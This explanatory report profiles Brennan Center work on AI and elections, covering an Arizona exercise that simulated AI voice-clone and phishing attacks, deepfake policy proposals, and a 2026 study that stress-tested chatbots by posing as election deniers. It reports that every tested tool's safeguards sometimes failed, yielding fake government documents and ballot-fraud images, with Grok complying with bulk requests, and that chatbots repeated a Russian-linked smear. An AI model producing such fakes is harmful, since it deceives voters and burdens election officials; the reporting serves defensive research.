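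As polls closed in the midterms on 3 November 2026, Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) described widespread reports of orderly, uninterrupted voting. This suggests that election offices coped without much of the federal support, but one calm day doesn't show that they could withstand a serious attack without it.

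## How did his election work lead him to AI, and what has he found and proposed?

Norden turned to AI because he thought it could worsen two problems he was already working on, insecure election technology and false claims about elections. His most detailed evidence comes from a study published in August 2026. In that study, popular chatbots rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections, but AI tools also made convincing fake evidence for those theories, and most chatbots could not recognise the fakes. He wants campaigns to label deceptive AI content and developers to be held responsible for harm they could have foreseen.

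### From voting machines to AI

Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 how he came to work on AI. Much of his program's work had been on election technology. Officials then began to receive threats from people who believed false claims about elections, and AI became a new source of such claims. Some election offices now use AI, but he is more concerned about how it affects what voters read and believe.

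The Brennan Center had been studying AI for more than a year when Norden gave a statement to a Senate forum on the subject in November 2023. In *AI Insight Forum*, Norden (2023) mostly described old attacks that AI would make easier. A caller could imitate a supervisor's voice and ask an election worker for a password. Activists could match voter rolls against unreliable data and challenge the registrations of thousands of eligible people. He also warned that politicians would dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

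He quoted Rivest and Schneier, who had both served on his 2006 task force, and concluded that the threats "may not be new, but they will become even more dangerous". A month earlier, the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) had urged election offices and their suppliers to defend against such threats with practices that experts had recommended for over a decade.

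In December 2023, the Center and two partner organisations helped Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, run a two-day exercise simulating AI attacks for officials from 14 of the state's 15 counties. Harris, Norden and colleagues (2024) described it in *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats*. Each team had a budget that covered only some of the security measures, and the organisers adjusted the attacks to what it bought. For example, a team that paid for training against fraudulent emails did not face the email attack. In another scenario, a clone of a state official's voice told offices to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order.

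The organisers used only AI tools that were free or cheap and needed no special skill. Most participants did not learn which material was fake until the end. But by the second day, many were asking callers for credentials and using group chats to check messages with the state.

Harris and Norden wrote the guide with Noah Praetz and Elizabeth Howard, and most of their advice was ordinary security practice. They told officials to use multifactor authentication, search regularly for accounts impersonating their office, and meet local journalists and lawyers well before the election. They also told officials to practise until they could update their website and all social media accounts in under 30 minutes. These steps help whether or not an attacker uses AI, but a single rehearsal can't show how well they would work in a real election.

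### What he asked lawmakers to do

In 2023, Norden asked Congress to require labels on substantially misleading AI images, video and audio in paid political ads. He also wanted federal standards for AI products in election offices, and a law against trying to stop people from voting by knowingly spreading false information about how to vote.

Norden and Daniel Weiner have worked together on regulating deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to pass for real. In February 2025, they and three colleagues published a broader set of proposals. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) recommended requiring disclosure for most political deepfakes and banning only the most harmful. Campaigns would have to label altered content if it gave a reasonable viewer a significantly different understanding of what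 had happened. In the 60 days before an election, the law would also ban people from knowingly spreading deepfakes with a strong potential to suppress votes, such as a fake scene of an inaccessible polling place. This narrow ban should be easier to defend against free speech challenges than a general one, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the person knew.

Section 230 of a 1996 federal law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. To make it easier to sue AI developers, Panditharatne and colleagues also asked Congress to consider clarifying that this protection does not cover companies whose own AI generates the content. They proposed regular audits and human review of risky decisions for the AI that some election offices use to match signatures on mail ballots or maintain voter rolls.

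Congress has not acted on most of this. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported after the November midterms that no federal law governs the use of AI in elections. States have done more. *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, from the free-market R Street Institute, counted 20 states with laws on deceptive AI election content, most of them passed in 2024. It found no documented case of enforcement in that year's election, so it is hard to tell whether the laws deter anyone.

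### The 2026 chatbot study

Between February and August 2026, Norden and six co-authors tested AI tools for *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, which the Brennan Center published that August. The six chatbots they tested were Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar.

Norden had expected worse results, because chatbots tend to flatter their users and give way under pressure. He feared they would become a new source of election lies. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and kept pressing after the first answer. All six chatbots still disputed every theory, including claims of rigged machines, mass voter fraud and fake ballots that appeared after the polls closed. They often praised the user's patriotism too, and Norden thought this tact might persuade suspicious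 people better than contempt would.

The details were less reliable. One answer in three had a factual error, one in three had a broken link or a misleading citation, and half had at least one of these faults. Some errors were small, such as one described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

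Many of the broken links led to Justice Department and CISA pages that the Trump administration had taken down. This complicates Norden's advice that chatbots should send people to official sources. He told Hendrix that he did not know what should happen if a formerly trusted agency began publishing bad information.

The researchers also tested whether AI tools would make fake evidence for the same theories. Every tool's safeguards failed at least some of the time, and the tools produced false government documents and scenes of ballot fraud that never happened. Most chatbots refused to help produce such material in bulk, but Grok complied. Like Norden's 2006 study of voting machines, these tests showed what an attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. They also didn't measure how many people would believe the fake evidence.

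Norden and Harris (2026) presented the tests in *The Second AI Election*, published in Just Security in September, and set out what companies, lawmakers and civil society should do before November. The title refers to 2024, which many commentators had expected to be the first AI election.

In October, Brennan Center researchers repeated the image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now responded to requests for fake images of election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic images it had sometimes made before. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Ahmed described only Gemini and Meta AI as more permissive,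 so the October article's title is broader than the results he reported.

He took OpenAI's change as proof that modest adjustments could work. He wanted companies to treat election content as a sensitive category, apply the same rules in every version of a product and refuse some deceptive requests outright.

### California's labelling law

Norden's proposals for dealing with fakes rely partly on provenance data, which is information attached to a file about how it was made. Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required developers to attach this data to the images, video and audio their AI systems generate, and to offer a free tool that detects their own system's output. The act covers systems with more than 1 million monthly users, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Large online platforms will have separate duties from January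 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

Norden sees it as a weakness that each company can label its content in a way that other companies' tools can't read. Google's detector may detect an image from Gemini when ChatGPT does not. He wants a common standard, or tools that can read every company's labels.

Norden and Ahmed seem to disagree about the law's early effect, probably because Gemini was an exception among chatbots that mostly failed. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini had begun to read provenance data after 2 August and had become better at identifying AI images. Its answers had also become more cautious, reporting what the data showed and advising the user to look for other evidence. Ahmed wrote in October that chatbots "still failed to spot AI-generated images" after the law took effect. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting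 AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) makes the narrower claim that most chatbots were not checking for the labels. Even Gemini can read a label only if the file still has one in a form it recognises.

The law apparently does not require companies to build their detection tools into their chatbots, so a chatbot can fail this test without its developer breaking the law. But some companies do seem to be breaking it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies that August, and several had yet to provide a detection tool, according to Compliance Week. California's lawmakers are already considering changes to several of the requirements.

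### Do other tests agree?

Other researchers have confirmed the study's most encouraging result. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked six AI models 2,400 questions about elections in ten states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reported that no model endorsed the misleading claims in the English questions more than 4 percent of the time, although Meta's and Google's models gave ambiguous answers to about a fifth of them. The researchers did not argue back, so their test was easier than Norden's in that respect. But they used newer models, including GPT-5.5, so his result is less likely to be peculiar to one generation of chatbots.

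They also asked ordinary questions about how to vote, which Norden's study did not cover. In English, 29 percent of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter. Two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for Election Day. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish.

Kevin Greene of Princeton, whose research Bode and Groome described, found that most answers about voting rules were accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time. Much of the difference comes from how accuracy is defined. If correct but incomplete answers count as accurate, the institute's English figure rises to about 88 percent. The institute had also chosen states where the rules were changing or in dispute.

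The conspiracy theories in Norden's study were old, and chatbots could draw on years of published fact-checks to rebut them. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, wrote 30 questions based on newer false stories, which China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries that appear above those results failed most often.

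Norden accepts that chatbots may struggle with new claims, but he told Hendrix that there is "not a lot of new" in election conspiracy theories. A new rumour about mail ballots usually repeats a theme that chatbots already rebut well.

An incident in October showed the limits of this argument. A video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a group with ties to Russia. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation, Jessica Brandt reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. She explained that new claims often fall into a "data void", a gap that lasts until reliable sources cover them.

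The incident does not directly contradict Norden, who was talking about claims that elections are rigged, not claims about candidates' conduct. But the accusation resembled one that Storm-1516 had spread in 2024 about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and the tools still repeated the new one. They could repeat a false story about a particular election worker or county in the same way.

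Whether chatbots change people's minds in the way Norden hopes also depends on choices that companies make, and he acknowledged that the good results might not last. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. Telling it to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory.

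### How much does AI affect elections?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that people overestimate AI's effect on elections and that alarmist talk could reduce trust in democracy. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* objects that fears about misinformation focus too heavily on supply, because cheaper fakes change little if few people see or believe them. News sources also have a strong reason to avoid fakes, since competitors could expose them and ruin their reputations.

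Outlets can still be fooled despite that incentive. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented journalists, and that some legitimate outlets had published them. Their publication does not show that the stories changed anyone's vote.

Norden largely agrees with the sceptics about AI in 2024. When Panditharatne and colleagues asked whether the fears and promises had been overhyped, they answered "Yes and no", but accepted that AI had not transformed the election and that the worst predictions had not come true. The Munich Security Conference also called the effect of AI disinformation that year negligible, citing new laws and self-regulation by companies among the reasons.

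If self-regulation did help, 2024 may be a poor guide to later elections. Early that year, technology companies signed an accord at Munich promising to limit deceptive uses of AI in elections. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that there had been no recent reporting on the companies' progress. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wants platforms to renew their 2024 commitments, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). In September 2026, Google and Microsoft did announce safeguards for the midterms, but a month later their tools repeated the Talarico story.

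Norden also worries about how quickly chatbot use has grown. About half of Americans now use chatbots, and one in four does so daily. Only 8 percent of adults had used one for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey that Bode and Groome cited, but that is still roughly 20 million people. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Sixty percent of Americans say they read AI search summaries, so the summaries' weaker results in NPR's test may matter more than the chatbots' stronger ones.

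Bode and Groome published their assessment two weeks after the midterms, but it drew on a meeting held days before the vote. It therefore describes how people used AI and does not assess whether AI changed any result.

A fake can also do harm without changing a vote, because election officials have to spend time and money responding to false claims and protecting their staff. Norden called this burden "a massive concern". It is hard to say how much of it comes from AI, since most of these claims were circulating before AI tools existed.
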